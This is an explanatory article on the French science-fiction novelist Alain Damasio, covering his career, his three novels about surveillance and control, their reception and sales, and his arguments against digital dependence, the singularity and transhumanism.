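# Alain Damasio: from business school to science fiction and the criticism of digital technology

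## How did a business school student become a novelist?

Alain Damasio (born Alain Raymond in Lyon in 1969) is a French science-fiction novelist and one of France's best-known critics of digital technology. He has published three novels, which have sold about 950,000 copies in total, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. All three are about power: who watches whom, and why people put up with it. According to the publisher's sheet for La Volte's *Le Dehors de toute chose*, a short book drawn from his first novel, French media often ask him about surveillance and transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits.

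In *Alain Damasio*, a profile for Villa Albertine, the French cultural institution that hosted him in San Francisco in 2022, Damasio describes himself as "one of the most techno-critical science fiction authors in France". He defines science fiction there as being about what technologies do to humans. He makes his argument in novels because, as he explains in EPS et Société's *La place de l'humain dans les sociétés contemporaines* (2026), science fiction reaches people who would never open an essay in philosophy or sociology but are happy to speculate about society. These readers take in the ideas by identifying with a character.

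### Leaving ESSEC

Damasio took a science baccalauréat, the exam that ends French secondary school, and then an intensive course to prepare for the entrance exams of the elite business schools. He got into ESSEC, one of the most selective of them, and left in 1991. An unsigned biography on the website Margins lists these steps and adds that he took his pen name in honour of his grandmother, Andrée Damasio. The biography is weak evidence for the origin of the name, though nothing contradicts it.

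It is less clear whether he left with a degree. Some biographical notes call him an ESSEC graduate, but according to ILB's *Alain Damasio*, published by the Berlin international literature festival, where he was a guest in 2021, he abandoned his studies at a business school in order to write. The wording at Margins, that he "left" in 1991, fits either version. Born in August 1969, he would normally have finished school in 1987, spent two years in the preparatory class and three at ESSEC, and graduated in 1992, a year after he left. But if he had skipped a year, he would have graduated in 1991, so the dates are only weak evidence. He probably dropped out, but it would take the school's records or a plain statement from Damasio to settle the question.

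He then withdrew to write, first in the Vercors, a mountain massif in south-eastern France, and afterwards in Nonza, a village in northern Corsica. He wrote many short stories as a young man. His first long work was *La Zone du Dehors* ("The Outer Zone"). Its publication date is uncertain, as La Volte gives 1997, the ILB biography 1999, and NewImages Hub's *Alain Damasio* 2001. In the Villa Albertine profile, Damasio says he started writing 25 years earlier, which fits 1997 much better than the time of his retreats, so he may be counting from his first book. He also says that writing was not always the obvious choice for him.

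### Discipline and control

*La Zone du Dehors* takes its view of power from the French philosophers Michel Foucault and Gilles Deleuze, and Damasio's later books also draw on them.

Foucault (1926–1984) described how, from the eighteenth century onwards, European institutions managed people by enclosing them. Schools, barracks, factories and prisons each had walls, a timetable and somebody in a position to watch. Observation controlled people more than punishment did. A person who might be watched at any time begins to act as if they always are, and after enough years follows the rules even when nobody is watching. Foucault called this discipline, and he called a society organised around such places a disciplinary society. A factory, for example, locks its gate behind the workers at the start of the shift. Everyone can see the gate and knows which side of it they are on, and the foreman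 has no authority over the workers once they leave in the evening.

Deleuze (1925–1995), a friend of Foucault's who wrote a book about him, argued in a short 1990 essay that this arrangement was giving way to what he called the control society, which steers people by continuous tracking and adjustment instead of confining them in institutions. For example, a person may move around freely with a card that opens doors when a computer accepts it, until one day the card is refused because a payment is late or a rule changed overnight. The card-holder is never locked in, but the checking never ends and there is no foreman to argue with. Because the computer refuses card-holders one at a time, they lack the shared place and opponent that allow factory workers to strike together.

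Publishers' notes tend to blur Foucault's ideas with Deleuze's. Several describe *La Zone du Dehors* as a novel about control societies inspired by Foucault, but the term "control societies" and the idea that they break sharply with disciplinary ones are Deleuze's. La Volte's sheet for *Le Dehors de toute chose* credits both men and lists examples of control in daily life, including self-censorship, citizens watching one another and the subtle management of crowds.

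Damasio has extended the idea from the pass to systems that people enter by choice, which interest him more. A card can still be refused, and a refusal at least annoys people. In an interview published by the French national centre for children's literature (CNLJ), he discussed *Scarlett et Novak*, his 2021 story about a young man and the artificial intelligence in his phone. He said that, without discipline or police, companies make an offer so convenient that people's wish for ease leads them into dependence. He made the political version of this argument in a 2017 interview with Ballast, *Alain Damasio : « Nous sommes tracés la moitié de notre temps éveillé »* ("We are tracked for half our waking hours"). He argued that governments keep citizens in a band of anxiety and comfort just below the point of revolt, and he credited Deleuze with the idea that power administers people's small daily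 fears. He calls the comfortable half of that band the "techno-cocoon".

Fiction with this much theory in it can become preachy. Alexander Dickow, an American poet and novelist who has translated Damasio's second novel into English, wrote in the magazine Strange Horizons that French science fiction in general leans towards ideological messages, sometimes to the point of "clunky didacticism". He does not criticise Damasio for this. He calls Damasio's books "anarcho-Deleuzian, vitalist allegories" and counts them among the challenging works of French science fiction. Dickow is not a neutral judge, however, because he and Damasio share a publisher.

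### Technocriticism and technophobia

In French debate, technocriticism (*technocritique*) means criticism of what technologies do to people and politics. It need not reject technology as such. Unlike a technophobe, who fears or dislikes machines, a technocritic asks who designed a machine, what habits it rewards and who profits from those habits, and may judge different machines differently.

Damasio puts himself firmly in the second camp. He told Ballast that he is no technophobe, and one remedy he proposed in that interview was for schools to teach children early on how a web page is built and how its design manipulates them. He described his position to the CNLJ as "technological epicureanism", after Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who recommended simple pleasures over lavish ones. It means keeping the tools one needs, avoiding what Damasio calls a technological orgy, and staying aware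 of one's dependence.

His habits look stricter than that. Ballast introduced him in 2017 as a novelist with neither a mobile phone nor a Facebook account, and in the Villa Albertine profile he says that Americans find life without a mobile phone almost unthinkable, well beyond any far-left position. A reader could fairly object that refusing a device most people now run their lives on is rejecting technology, whatever he calls it. He concedes part of the point, since he told the CNLJ that for migrants the smartphone is a tool of survival. The distinction remains plausible in his case because he has spent a good deal of his working life making things for screens and loudspeakers.

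### La Volte

For years Damasio barely had a publisher. The fullest account comes from Mathias Échenay, whom Élodie Ganneau interviewed in May 2015 for a master's thesis on specialist publishers, *Les maisons d'édition spécialisées dans les littératures de l'imaginaire* (Ganneau, 2016). Échenay had also attended a business school, in Toulouse, and then worked in publishing sales. He tried to place Damasio's *La Zone du Dehors*, but every publisher he approached refused it. CyLibris, a tiny house in which Échenay held shares, eventually published it. It sold books only over the internet and printed copies in batches of ten.

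Échenay wanted Damasio to have what he called a real editor for his second novel, *La Horde du Contrevent* ("The Horde of Counterwind"). He introduced Damasio to Jacques Chambon, one of the most respected science-fiction editors in France, who was then at the large publisher Flammarion. Chambon died before he and Damasio could do much work together. Damasio then persuaded Échenay to set up a publishing house for him. The house, La Volte, shares its name with the rebel movement in *La Zone du Dehors*. It opened in 2004 with *La Horde* as its first book.

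Damasio prompted the founding of La Volte and was its first author, but calling him a "co-founder" overstates his role. Échenay says he created the company himself. In its sheet for the 2024 anniversary edition of *La Horde du Contrevent*, La Volte says it was founded to publish the novel and does not mention Damasio as a founder.

La Volte presents itself as a "horde" of friends and enthusiasts, the *voltés*. Échenay told Ganneau that it published five or six books a year and had no salaried staff. He ran it without pay, at night and at weekends, while working by day as managing director of a book distribution company. He paid the art director, proofreader and translators by the job. Volunteers handled much of the rest, including the website, social media accounts and e-books. When one of them complained that there were no e-books, Échenay told him to make some. Several people might vote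 on the stories for an anthology. Unsolicited manuscripts piled up until an annual sorting day at his home, when the group rejected about 80 per cent. Échenay admitted that he then did nothing with the rest.

Échenay said his editorial line was his own taste, so the members of the collective share the work more than the decisions.

Échenay called the business an "anti-model". He drew up no budget for individual titles, and some sold 300 of the 1,500 copies printed. He estimated that a publisher needs to release 12 to 15 books a year to support even one salary, and he preferred to keep his day job and publish only what he loved. Income from Damasio and Stéphane Beauverger, his other widely read author, made up for the books that lost money, though not every year, and he had recently had to put in some of his own money. The arrangement suits Damasio, who needs about ten years for each novel.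 Échenay said that ordinary publishers drop an author whose first three titles fail to sell.

La Volte has long published writers other than Damasio, its first author. For its tenth anniversary, it published *Clameurs*, in which Richard Comballot interviewed seven of its French writers, including Damasio, about their social origins and working methods. Ten years later, it published *V. Vingt ans de Volte* (2024), an album of illustrations for twenty of its books, two of them by Damasio.

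### Games, sound and stage

In 2008, four years after *La Horde*, Damasio co-founded Dontnod, a video game studio in Paris. In *Interview d'Alain Damasio* (Damasio, Delbouille and colleagues, 2018), he says it began over beers in Parisian bars with the artist Aleksi Briclot and a few others. Then a Bulgarian investor put in money, the French state helped, and the studio hired roughly one person a week in its first year, growing to 70 employees. Its later games include *Life is Strange*.

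He went into games for much the same reason he gives for writing science fiction. He said that his novels reached educated readers like himself, and that talking only to them was too easy. Teenagers were forming their identities through games more than through music or television series. He wanted to bring fairly radical political ideas into an entertainment medium, and he spent three years trying.

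The result was *Remember Me* (2013), an action game about a world where people can digitise their memories. It is set in 2084, the same year as *La Zone du Dehors*. Damasio led a team of eight writers, who produced a "bible" of more than a thousand pages describing the game's world. Each week he had pairs of writers work out one piece of it, such as the future of food or of control technologies. In one part of the game, the player literally controls another person's mind by entering their memory and cutting and reordering events until they remember something else.

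Much of the bible for *Remember Me* went unused, because the artists and designers were free to ignore it and often did. An action game also leaves little room for dialogue and almost none for a character's inner life. The political content was indirect. It appeared in graffiti on the city walls, and Beauverger, who also worked on the script, slipped ideas from Foucault into the enemies' cries. A player could easily finish the game without noticing. In 2017, four years after the release, Damasio told Ballast that video games were among the outlets that drain off anger before it can turn into politics, which is in some tension with his having worked on one. He would presumably answer that a game can subvert as well as distract, as he had hoped *Remember Me* would.

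His work in sound is closer to his books. He has said that his prose is physical and rhythmic, and that reading it aloud takes writing back to its origin in speech. In 2008 the electronic musician Rone built a track, "Bora Vocal", around a recording of Damasio reading from the diary he kept while writing *La Horde*. In 2014, five years before *Les Furtifs* was published, Damasio and the sound directors Floriane Pochon and Tony Regnauld started Phonophore, a set of 42 audio pieces from the world of the novel. His radio work *Fragments hackés d'un futur qui résiste* ("Hacked fragments of a resisting future") won a grand prize from the SGDL, a French authors' society, according to NewImages Hub.

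Damasio reads his own texts on stage, and he likes the fright of having to get the vocal gesture right the first time, as in calligraphy. Some of these readings are also political meetings. At the engineering school CentraleSupélec, he read extracts to develop his critique of technology, then held a discussion with a group opposed to a new rail line and to building over farmland. Other performers have also used his work, including the actor Benjamin Mayet, who cut *La Zone du Dehors* down to a monologue that he performs. La Volte published the monologue in 2016 as *Le Dehors de toute chose*, with a new essay by Damasio.

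Damasio ranks his work in television, radio, games, theatre and comics below the novel. He told Delbouille and her colleagues that he had found nothing else that goes as deep, and he doubted that the other work had made him a better writer, though scriptwriting had perhaps tightened his storytelling a little. He had most valued working in a team, including the arguments.

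## What do his three novels say about control, and how were they received?

### *La Zone du Dehors*: a city that grades its citizens

According to Mérard's *La frontière, condition préalable à la liberté* (2013), Damasio started writing *La Zone du Dehors* in 1992, soon after leaving ESSEC, and revised it for La Volte's 2007 edition. The story takes place in 2084 in Cerclon, a city on a satellite of Saturn, where people settled after a fourth world war devastated the Earth. Cerclon looks like a well-run social democracy. A computer system manages its industry, energy and population, and most citizens are content.

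The city's ranking system, the Clastre, sorts citizens into five classes, and a citizen's rank is also their name. The president is A, his 25 ministers have the other single letters, and workers, officials and the unemployed have five-letter names. The main character, a university teacher, is officially Captp, or Capt for short. Every two years the Clastre ranks everybody again using tests, interviews, questionnaires and reports, some of them written by other citizens. Capt takes his students through the procedure in ten steps, which Mérard condenses to four. The system breaks a person down into traits, compares each trait with the current norm, recombines the traits into a profile and turns the profile into a grade.

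Cerclon runs on few orders because the grade decides a person's job, district and name, so people have good reason to guess what the assessors want and do it in advance. Any neighbour or colleague may write a report, so it is safest to behave this way all the time. Because promotion is possible, a low grade looks like a personal failing, and a citizen who resents it can try for a better one in two years. The top class has only 26 places, one for each letter of the alphabet, and nobody can enter until somebody else leaves, so people who might have rebelled together compete instead. Capt tells his students that the more effective a power is meant to be, the less it shows itself as power.

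The city also has watchtowers, which Damasio took from Foucault, but any citizen may go up and use them. The buildings are transparent. When Capt tries a tower, he admits that he enjoys it and feels like God behind the binoculars. For Glise de la Rivière, in *Littérature et science-fiction*, this is the main difference from George Orwell's *1984*, where the state watches from above. In Cerclon power is horizontal, and people come to want the surveillance. No law forbids them to leave the city, but about 400 cameras monitor the boundary, and the authorities regard anyone who crosses it as a potential delinquent.

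Mérard calls this regime totalitarian and cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that terror was the essence of totalitarian government. The word seems too strong for most of life in Cerclon, where citizens mainly fear a bad grade and the suspicion of their neighbours. Arendt had regimes of mass murder in mind. President A describes his own system better, as "an optimum alienation under the appearance of total freedom".

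The rebels, the Volte, want to wake people up more than they want to take power. They begin with recorded speeches and "clamours", pellets a little bigger than a fingernail that play ten seconds of sound whenever someone comes within six metres. Then they turn to violence, fixing blades to automatic doors and storming the television tower, where the authorities capture Capt. The citizens vote to shut him in the Cube, a huge radioactive waste dump. This amounts to a death sentence, so the city still keeps some physical force in reserve. The attack becomes the plot of a video game, *Capturez Capt*, which portrays Capt as a bloodthirsty revolutionary, although he has never killed anyone.

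Capt survives the Cube and persuades part of the population to leave with him for the Dehors, the empty land outside, where they establish several cities, each different from the others. Mérard reads this as a defence of borders, because Cerclon has dissolved the lines between public and private and between a person and their job, and the rebels have to draw new ones before they can be free. According to Glise de la Rivière, the government has hidden a tiny camera in Capt's eye and uses the pictures to spy on the new society and kill members of the Volte. When Capt finds out, he blinds himself.

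In keeping with the distrust of images, Damasio hardly describes the several characters who take turns narrating, so the reader has to recognise each one by their way of speaking. In his afterword to the 2007 edition, he admitted that he had thought he was ahead of his time, but by then the police were using DNA to find stolen scooters, and an English town was using loudspeakers to tell people to pick up their litter.

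### *La Horde du Contrevent*: walking against the wind

*La Horde du Contrevent* (2004) is set in a world swept by a violent wind, with no computers or cameras. A group of 23 people, trained for the task since childhood, walk into the wind to find its source. They are the 34th Horde, and the 33 before them all failed over 800 years, according to French Rights' *The Horde of Counterwind*, a literary agency's page for foreign publishers.

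The novel continues the same argument. In *La Zone du Dehors*, Capt thinks that the people of Cerclon have gone slack because its architects made the physical world too easy to live in. In *La Horde*, Damasio removes all of that ease. His characters call what they do *contrer*, to counter, so each step forward is a small act of resistance. Unlike a control society, which deals with people one at a time, the Horde can advance only as a group. Golgoth breaks the trail, Erg defends the group, Oroshi studies the wind and Sov, the scribe, keeps the record.

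Tisserand (2023), in *Entre flow & flou*, treats movement as the central idea of all three novels. She calls *La Horde* a novelisation of *A Thousand Plateaus*, the 1980 book by Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari that also supplies the novel's epigraph. The character Lerdoan distinguishes speed, a quantity, from movement, the capacity to break with what one was and become something else. He calls this capacity another name for freedom. The way out is therefore no longer a place, as it was in the first novel. Chauvin, in *Figures de l'ouvert chez Alain Damasio*, finds a similar change between *La Zone du Dehors* and Damasio's 2012 short stories, from a physical outside to an inner opening through the imagination.

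The members of the Horde did not choose their task, though they can decide how to carry it out. Other people picked them when they were small children and gave each of them a single function. That is stricter than the Clastre, under which citizens can change class every two years.

Damasio used the page layout to represent the group. The narrators change constantly, and a typographic sign, or glyph, before each passage shows who is speaking. The reader has to learn the signs, much as one gets to know the members of a team. The page numbers run backwards, so the reader, like the walkers, can always see how far is left. Sov records the wind in commas and full stops, and in the epigraph the words disappear, leaving only punctuation. When the Horde's goshawk keeper dies, a line of punctuation marks traces his bird's flight.

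### *Les Furtifs*: creatures nobody can observe

Damasio returned to surveillance in *Les Furtifs* (2019), set in France around 2040. Companies have bought the profitable cities, including the town of Orange, which belongs to the telecoms company Orange. According to the summary from the publisher, La Volte, companies divide their cities into standard, premium and privilege zones, and residents' subscriptions determine which zones they can use. Residents wear a ring that links them to digital services and gives each a personalised AI as a second self.

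The ring and the private streets depend on each other. A company can only charge for a street if it knows who is walking down it and what they have paid, and the ring provides that information. The ring also records what people want, so the company can sell it to them. Someone who walks down the street without leaving a trace is trespassing, has not paid, and is missing from the company's data.

The furtifs are creatures that leave no trace. They live in blind spots, absorb plants, animals and objects, and constantly change shape. A furtif freezes and dies when a human sees it. Lorca Varèse, a sociologist, joins an army unit that hunts them because he is looking for his missing daughter, Tishka. *Mutations furtives* (Tribotté, 2025) follows his change from hunter to fugitive. Lorca first learns to track the furtifs by ear instead of by sight, and gradually stops treating the world as a set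 of targets. Tishka turns out to be alive and free. She has become part furtif, and may have wanted to.

The typography goes further here than in *La Horde*. Damasio worked with the graphic designer Esther Szac to give the narrators their own marks within the letters. Extra dots appear over some of Lorca's letters, while Sahar, Tishka's mother, has lost the dots on her j's. The dot stands for Tishka, and it returns to Sahar's text after she and Lorca are reunited. Damasio has said that a missing dot can make a reader feel grief without noticing why, though some readers will presumably see no meaning in the marks.

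### Is flight a political answer?

Most of the rebels in *Les Furtifs* try to slip out of the system instead of confronting it. Chambarlhac (2019), in *Alain Damasio, Les furtifs*, defends this by citing Deleuze, who says that nothing is more active than fleeing, and that one can make a system leak as one bursts a pipe. The argument works fairly well for the cities in the novel, because a company that depends on data and subscriptions loses something with every person it cannot track.

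The rebels also flee together, and Tribotté contrasts them with characters in other contemporary French novels who vanish from society alone. Groups in *Les Furtifs* live on rooftops and on islands in the Rhône, and Sahar teaches for free outside the privatised schools. One model for these groups is marronage, the flight of enslaved people into forests and marshes beyond their masters' reach. Chambarlhac, a historian of the labour movement, adds the *en-dehors* ("outsider"), a figure from 1890s French anarchism who left capitalist society to live by other rules, for the group's sake as much as his own. He thinks the novel is closer to a parable about the present-day far left than to science fiction, and too optimistic to be simply a dystopia. Duret (2021), in *Habiter les interstices et leurs possibilités*, also treats utopia in Damasio as an aspiration, a sense of what is already possible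 in the gaps of the present, rather than a plan for a perfect city.

Tribotté is sympathetic too, but he doubts that everyone is able to live like this. Near the end of the novel, a voice urges readers to break their routines and overturn everything every day. People with small children or two jobs can hardly do that, and Tribotté sees a risk of elitism. He also points out that this language is close to management talk. Lorca notices the resemblance when a colleague briefs the army on the furtifs, and he wonders whether constant mobility, surprise and adaptation are what disruptive managers preach. Tribotté cites the critic Frédéric Claisse, who argued that Deleuze's terms for escape have turned out to describe control societies rather well, and found this especially awkward for a novelist from a business school.

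The plot may contain a more serious difficulty. Gorner, who speaks for the technocratic state, wants to clear the squats and wastelands and pass laws that would open all housing to surveillance, rather than chase every furtif. These measures would eliminate the places where people can hide. Flight can delay capture by such an opponent, but somebody also has to hold on to the land and fight over the law.

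Damasio seems to know this. Some of the later voices in the novel argue for "fluid" political structures, and one of them imagines activists settling on new islands as they rise from the sea and growing what they can there. Tribotté sees this mixture of militancy, flexible institutions and experimental communities as a partial reply. The programme is more modest and more convincing than permanent metamorphosis, though Damasio leaves it vague.

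### Men at the centre

The heroes have also drawn criticism. Tribotté reports that feminist readers have accused *La Zone du Dehors* of having a macho narrator and a male gaze, and of putting women in secondary and sexualised roles. An anonymous analysis of *Les Furtifs* on the website Dérivation calculates that Lorca narrates 40 per cent of the novel, despite its many voices. It also describes the plot as an old one, in which a man wins back his wife and child by proving himself through heroic deeds.

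Tribotté says that Damasio took note of the complaints about his first novel and tried to do better. He points to the couple in *Les Furtifs*, where the man follows grief and intuition and the woman is the analytical one. He also observes that a father had already lost a daughter in one of Damasio's earlier stories, so the theme is not only a patriarchal one. The reply is reasonable, but the feminist article that Tribotté cites against *La Zone du Dehors* appeared in 2020, a year after *Les Furtifs*, so it cannot have influenced that book. Damasio may have heard the same objections earlier.

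### Prizes and sales

The bookseller Indigo's page for *Horde of the Counterwind* credits Damasio with three Grands Prix de l'Imaginaire, a leading French award for science fiction and fantasy. Two were for novels. *La Horde du Contrevent* won the prize for best French-language novel in 2006, and *Les Furtifs* won it in 2020, but *La Zone du Dehors* never did. The third was for a short story, "Serf-made-man ?", in 2018.

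*La Zone du Dehors* won the European Utopiales Prize in 2007, after La Volte had reissued it. The agency French Rights also lists it as the winner of the 2006 Imaginales prize, which is awarded by high-school students. This is probably a mistake, because in 2006 the novel existed only in the old CyLibris edition. The agency also says that *La Horde* won three prizes but names only one, so the Imaginales prize may well be one of the other two. The magazine *Lire* chose *Les Furtifs* as its book of the year for 2019.

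Readers have been at least as enthusiastic as juries. *La Horde* came twelfth in a *Le Monde* reader poll of the best novels, according to French Rights and the American publisher, although La Volte puts it in the top ten.

The sales figures all come from businesses that sell the books:

| Source | Date | Book | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Volte | 2016 | *La Zone du Dehors*, Folio paperback only | over 60,000 |
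| French Rights | undated, 2019 or later | *La Zone du Dehors* | 100,000 |
| French Rights | undated, 2019 or later | *La Horde du Contrevent* | 300,000 |
| French Rights | undated, 2019 or later | *Les Furtifs* | 100,000 |
| La Volte | March 2024 | *La Horde du Contrevent* | over 475,000 |
| Akademibokhandeln | undated | all three novels | about 950,000 |

The agency's figures add up to 500,000, little more than half of the Swedish bookseller's total. Some of the gap comes from later sales, since *La Horde* alone had passed 475,000 copies by March 2024. But a total of 950,000 would require another 475,000 from the other two novels and any sales of *La Horde* since then, and nobody has published a breakdown. The 475,000 figure for *La Horde* is the most useful because it has a date and comes from the book's publisher.

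### The English translation and *Expedition 33*

Publishers in Germany, Italy and Russia bought *La Horde* before any in the English-speaking world did. Abrams Press published Alexander Dickow's translation as *Horde of the Counterwind* on 13 October 2026. *Out This Month* (Cordasco, 2026), a monthly list of translated speculative fiction, included the book with the publisher's description but did not assess it. English-language reviews were still hard to find in early December.

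The publisher has tied the book to a video game, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* (2025), by Sandfall Interactive, a small studio in Montpellier. The game sold more than 3.3 million copies in about a month, according to *The story behind "Clair Obscur"*, an interview published by the CNC, the French national film centre. Once a year, a being known as the Paintress paints a number on a monolith, one lower than the year before, and everyone of that age vanishes. Each year a new expedition sets out to stop her.

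The publisher's page, Abrams' *Horde of the Counterwind*, calls the novel the "basis" of the game in one paragraph and "a major inspiration" in another. Only the second description matches what the developers have said. Before the launch, the creative director, Guillaume Broche, said in PlayStation Blog's *Clair Obscur* that the team "also took inspiration" from the novel for the narrative, and he mentioned the Japanese series *Attack on Titan* in the same answer. The lead programmer, Tom Guillermin, was more cautious in Unreal Engine's *Inside the development journey of Clair Obscur* (2025), saying that the game took "some inspiration" from the novel. Broche went furthest in an interview quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur*, where he called the book "one major inspiration", especially for the human stories within a travelling group, and joked that fans should learn French to read it.

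Neither man described the game as an adaptation, and it has its own plot and setting. The number 33 and the countdown recall the novel's 33 failed Hordes and falling page numbers. But when PlayStation Blog asked Broche about the title, he did not mention the novel. He said "Clair Obscur" came from a French artistic movement of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and he explained "Expedition 33" through the game's story.

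## What does he argue about digital control and AI?

Damasio criticizes digital technology in interviews and talks as well as in his fiction. He made most of his argument in a 2017 interview with Ballast, five years before his stay in San Francisco. He argued that people constantly leave traces online, and that companies design websites to hold their attention and make them dependent. He also argued that digital devices relieve frustration so quickly that anger never builds into political action, so people consent to a system of control without being forced. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

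### From tracking to consent

The claim about traces is the easiest to accept, though his figure is loose. He says that people spend half their waking time on screens, and concludes that companies track them for that half. He gives no source for the figure, and not all screen time is online. But a phone can also record its owner's location while in a pocket, so half may be too low for some people. The traces matter to him because of what companies do with them. He told Kempf (2020), in *Pour le déconfinement, je rêve d'un carnaval des fous*, an interview from the first Covid lockdown, that the companies' core business is to design dependence and resell the traces.

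He uses himself as an example of how the designs work. He loves football and reads articles on the website SoFoot. By the time he has scrolled through the comments below an article, his attention is flagging. At the bottom of the page he finds six boxes of clickbait, with headlines such as "The 20 most beautiful footballers' wives". He understands how the page works and what lies behind it, but he clicks anyway.

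This is one man's anecdote, but it usefully distinguishes understanding from self-control. Trécourt (2019), in *For the Love and Hate of Smartphones*, reports that nine out of ten users never leave home without their phone and that they look at it almost 100 times a day. These broader figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of those looks are to check the time or the next train.

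Damasio calls the result the techno-cocoon (*techno-cocon*), a comfortable shell of devices and services that satisfies desires quickly and so weakens the will to revolt. He dates it from the arrival of the internet around 1995. *Le théâtre de science-fiction et d'anticipation*, Facente and Bébin's teaching pack for a theatre in Saint-Étienne, quotes his description of it as a sphere that pampers and shelters us but also shuts us in. In his examples, a sexually frustrated person watches pornography, and someone who needs to let off steam goes on Twitter. Someone with no power at work becomes a king in an online game, where he can die 53 times and come back to life.

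Damasio summed up the politics of digital control for EPS et Société by contrasting Orwell's Big Brother, who crushes people from above, with "Big Mother", who consoles and reassures them, calming fears that she has quietly stirred up herself. People accept her control and even ask for it. He told Kempf that he had never believed power is simply imposed from above, and that people have an enormous capacity for voluntary servitude. Nobody forces them to join Facebook or search with Google, he said, and the fight is first of all with oneself.

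That is hard to reconcile with the football page. If the design works even on a man who understands it, his click is poor evidence of consent. Damasio claims both that companies do all they can to create dependence and that there is always a way to refuse. Both can be true, but then consent comes in degrees, and it is weakest where refusing would mean losing contacts or a job.

### Does the techno-cocoon drain political anger?

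Damasio told Ballast that politics is a desire that takes a long time to put together. Starting Nuit Debout, the movement that occupied French squares in 2016, took work, and the anger behind such a movement needs time to build up and take shape. He calls this slow anger the *rage du sage*, the rage of the wise. He thinks people now dissipate it at a keyboard or in front of a film before it can become public.

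The argument is weakest here because it assumes that letting anger out uses it up, which is doubtful. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), the psychologist Brad Bushman had angry students hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had provoked them. They ended up angrier than students who had done nothing. Spending an evening posting angrily online may have the same effect.

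Studies of whole populations have found mixed results. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) compared Italian municipalities with better and worse access to broadband. Up to 2008, broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections, as Damasio might expect. But it also helped local protest groups to form, and after these came together as the Five Star Movement, the fall in turnout largely reversed. The evidence on street protest goes against him. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) found that wider use of the social network VK led to more and larger protests in Russian cities in 2011.

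A French counterexample came a year after the Ballast interview, when the yellow vests, many of them low-paid workers, organised through Facebook groups and blocked roundabouts across the country. Smartphones had evidently not put an end to their anger. Damasio supported the movement, and in 2020 he told Kempf that it had politicised many people who had never been on a demonstration before. He could still argue that quick online mobilisation produces movements that do not last, which would fit his emphasis on time, but that is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2017.

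### The singularity as a religious story

His other main target is the singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. Damasio told Ballast that the story follows a Christian plot, with Kurzweil as the prophet and the AI as Christ returning to redeem humanity's sins. In this story, humans cannot run their own world and are polluting the Earth, but the AI will know what to do and will even plug the hole in the ozone layer. He abbreviates "true artificial intelligence" in French to IAV, which sounds like Yahvé, the French for Yahweh.

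He had made a more serious version of the argument three years earlier, at a conference of the Semaines sociales de France, an annual Catholic gathering on social questions. In the transcript, Borrel, Damasio and Vasseur (2014), *L'imaginaire des technosciences*, he argues that people need such a myth now because they live among machines they do not understand, and they make up stories to explain them, as medieval people did with the forests they feared. He also sees religion in the contempt for the body and in the hope of moving one's memory into silicon.

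One of Damasio's jokes is based on a mistake. He says that Kurzweil first announced the singularity for 2029, realised he might still be alive by then, and postponed it to 2045. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* already predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

Damasio's objection to the whole story is that "we are the ones who program it". In 2017 that sounded like common sense. Since then, companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly by training them. Engineers write the learning procedure, and the system adjusts billions of internal numbers until it performs well on huge amounts of text and practice problems. Nobody writes the answers, and the engineers often cannot explain how the system reaches them. As of late 2026, the best models do expert work in programming and mathematics.

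Even if people did write every line, the objection would not refute those who expect very capable machines, because they already know that humans build them. Programmers have been losing to their own chess programs for decades. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same again. One can doubt that this would go on for long, but the argument doesn't depend on who built the first machine.

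The objection holds against the idea of AI as a saviour. A system that a company trains will reflect the company's choices, and there is no reason to expect it to repair the climate for humanity. The objection also counters the passivity that Damasio dislikes in prophecy, which "makes you want to wait". But "we" is too broad, because most of Damasio's readers have never programmed an AI and have no say over those who do. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, the philosopher Anne Alombert (2025) addresses this problem by asking whether people could produce AI collectively, to escape the control of private companies that run it opaquely.

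At the 2014 round table, Damasio said that the transhumanists write fiction as he does, but with large financial interests behind them, so their fiction can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is his strongest point about the singularity, but it undercuts mockery of their ideas, because a self-fulfilling prophecy comes true. Philippe Borrel, the documentary maker who spoke beside him, asked whether those ideas were really so delirious, given that Google had hired Kurzweil and opened a subsidiary devoted to longevity.

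### Very human rather than transhuman

Damasio thinks people should make full use of the abilities they already have before they look for new ones. He titled a 2014 TEDxParis talk "Très humain plutôt que transhumain ?" ("Very human rather than transhuman?"). At the round table that year, he contrasted a life lived with all the power of our humanity to the childish wish to be all-powerful. He told Ballast that transhumanism appeals to people because most have little say over their work or schooling, and it offers them elastic muscles, a bigger memory and digital immortality, in which a computer imitates a dead person from the traces they left. Borrowing an idea from Nietzsche, he argues that nearly everybody is cut off from what they are capable of, and that an upgrade would not change this.

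The contrast is attractive as advice to healthy people, but it does not help someone whose body no longer works. Borrel's documentary, which the audience at the round table had just watched, shows paralysed patients controlling a computer by thought through implants. A few minutes later, Damasio gave "With my brain I will move an object" as an example of magical thinking, but this is what the implants let those patients do. His position needs to distinguish repairing a body from enhancing it, and he did not do so at the round table.

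He is also too quick to call transhumanism "ultra-individual". Roux (2023) reports that in the early 2000s more than 40 per cent of the movement's members were "technoprogressives", roughly the left-wing branch, against about 20 per cent who were libertarians. Most French-speaking transhumanists later became technoprogressives too. Damasio's description fits Silicon Valley better than it fits French transhumanists.

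### *Scarlett et Novak*

His most direct fiction about AI is *Scarlett et Novak* (2021), a short story that he first wrote for adults and then published for teenagers. Novak is a young man with a "brightphone" and an AI assistant called Scarlett, who coaches his running, monitors his heartbeat, guides him through the city and backs up his whole life in the cloud. Two attackers chase him, and Barnes & Noble's page for the book suggests that they may want the AI more than Novak. They catch him and take the phone, and he loses Scarlett. He can no longer pay for anything or find his way, and he feels that he has lost his identity. At the end he looks up at the clouds and rediscovers the world around him.

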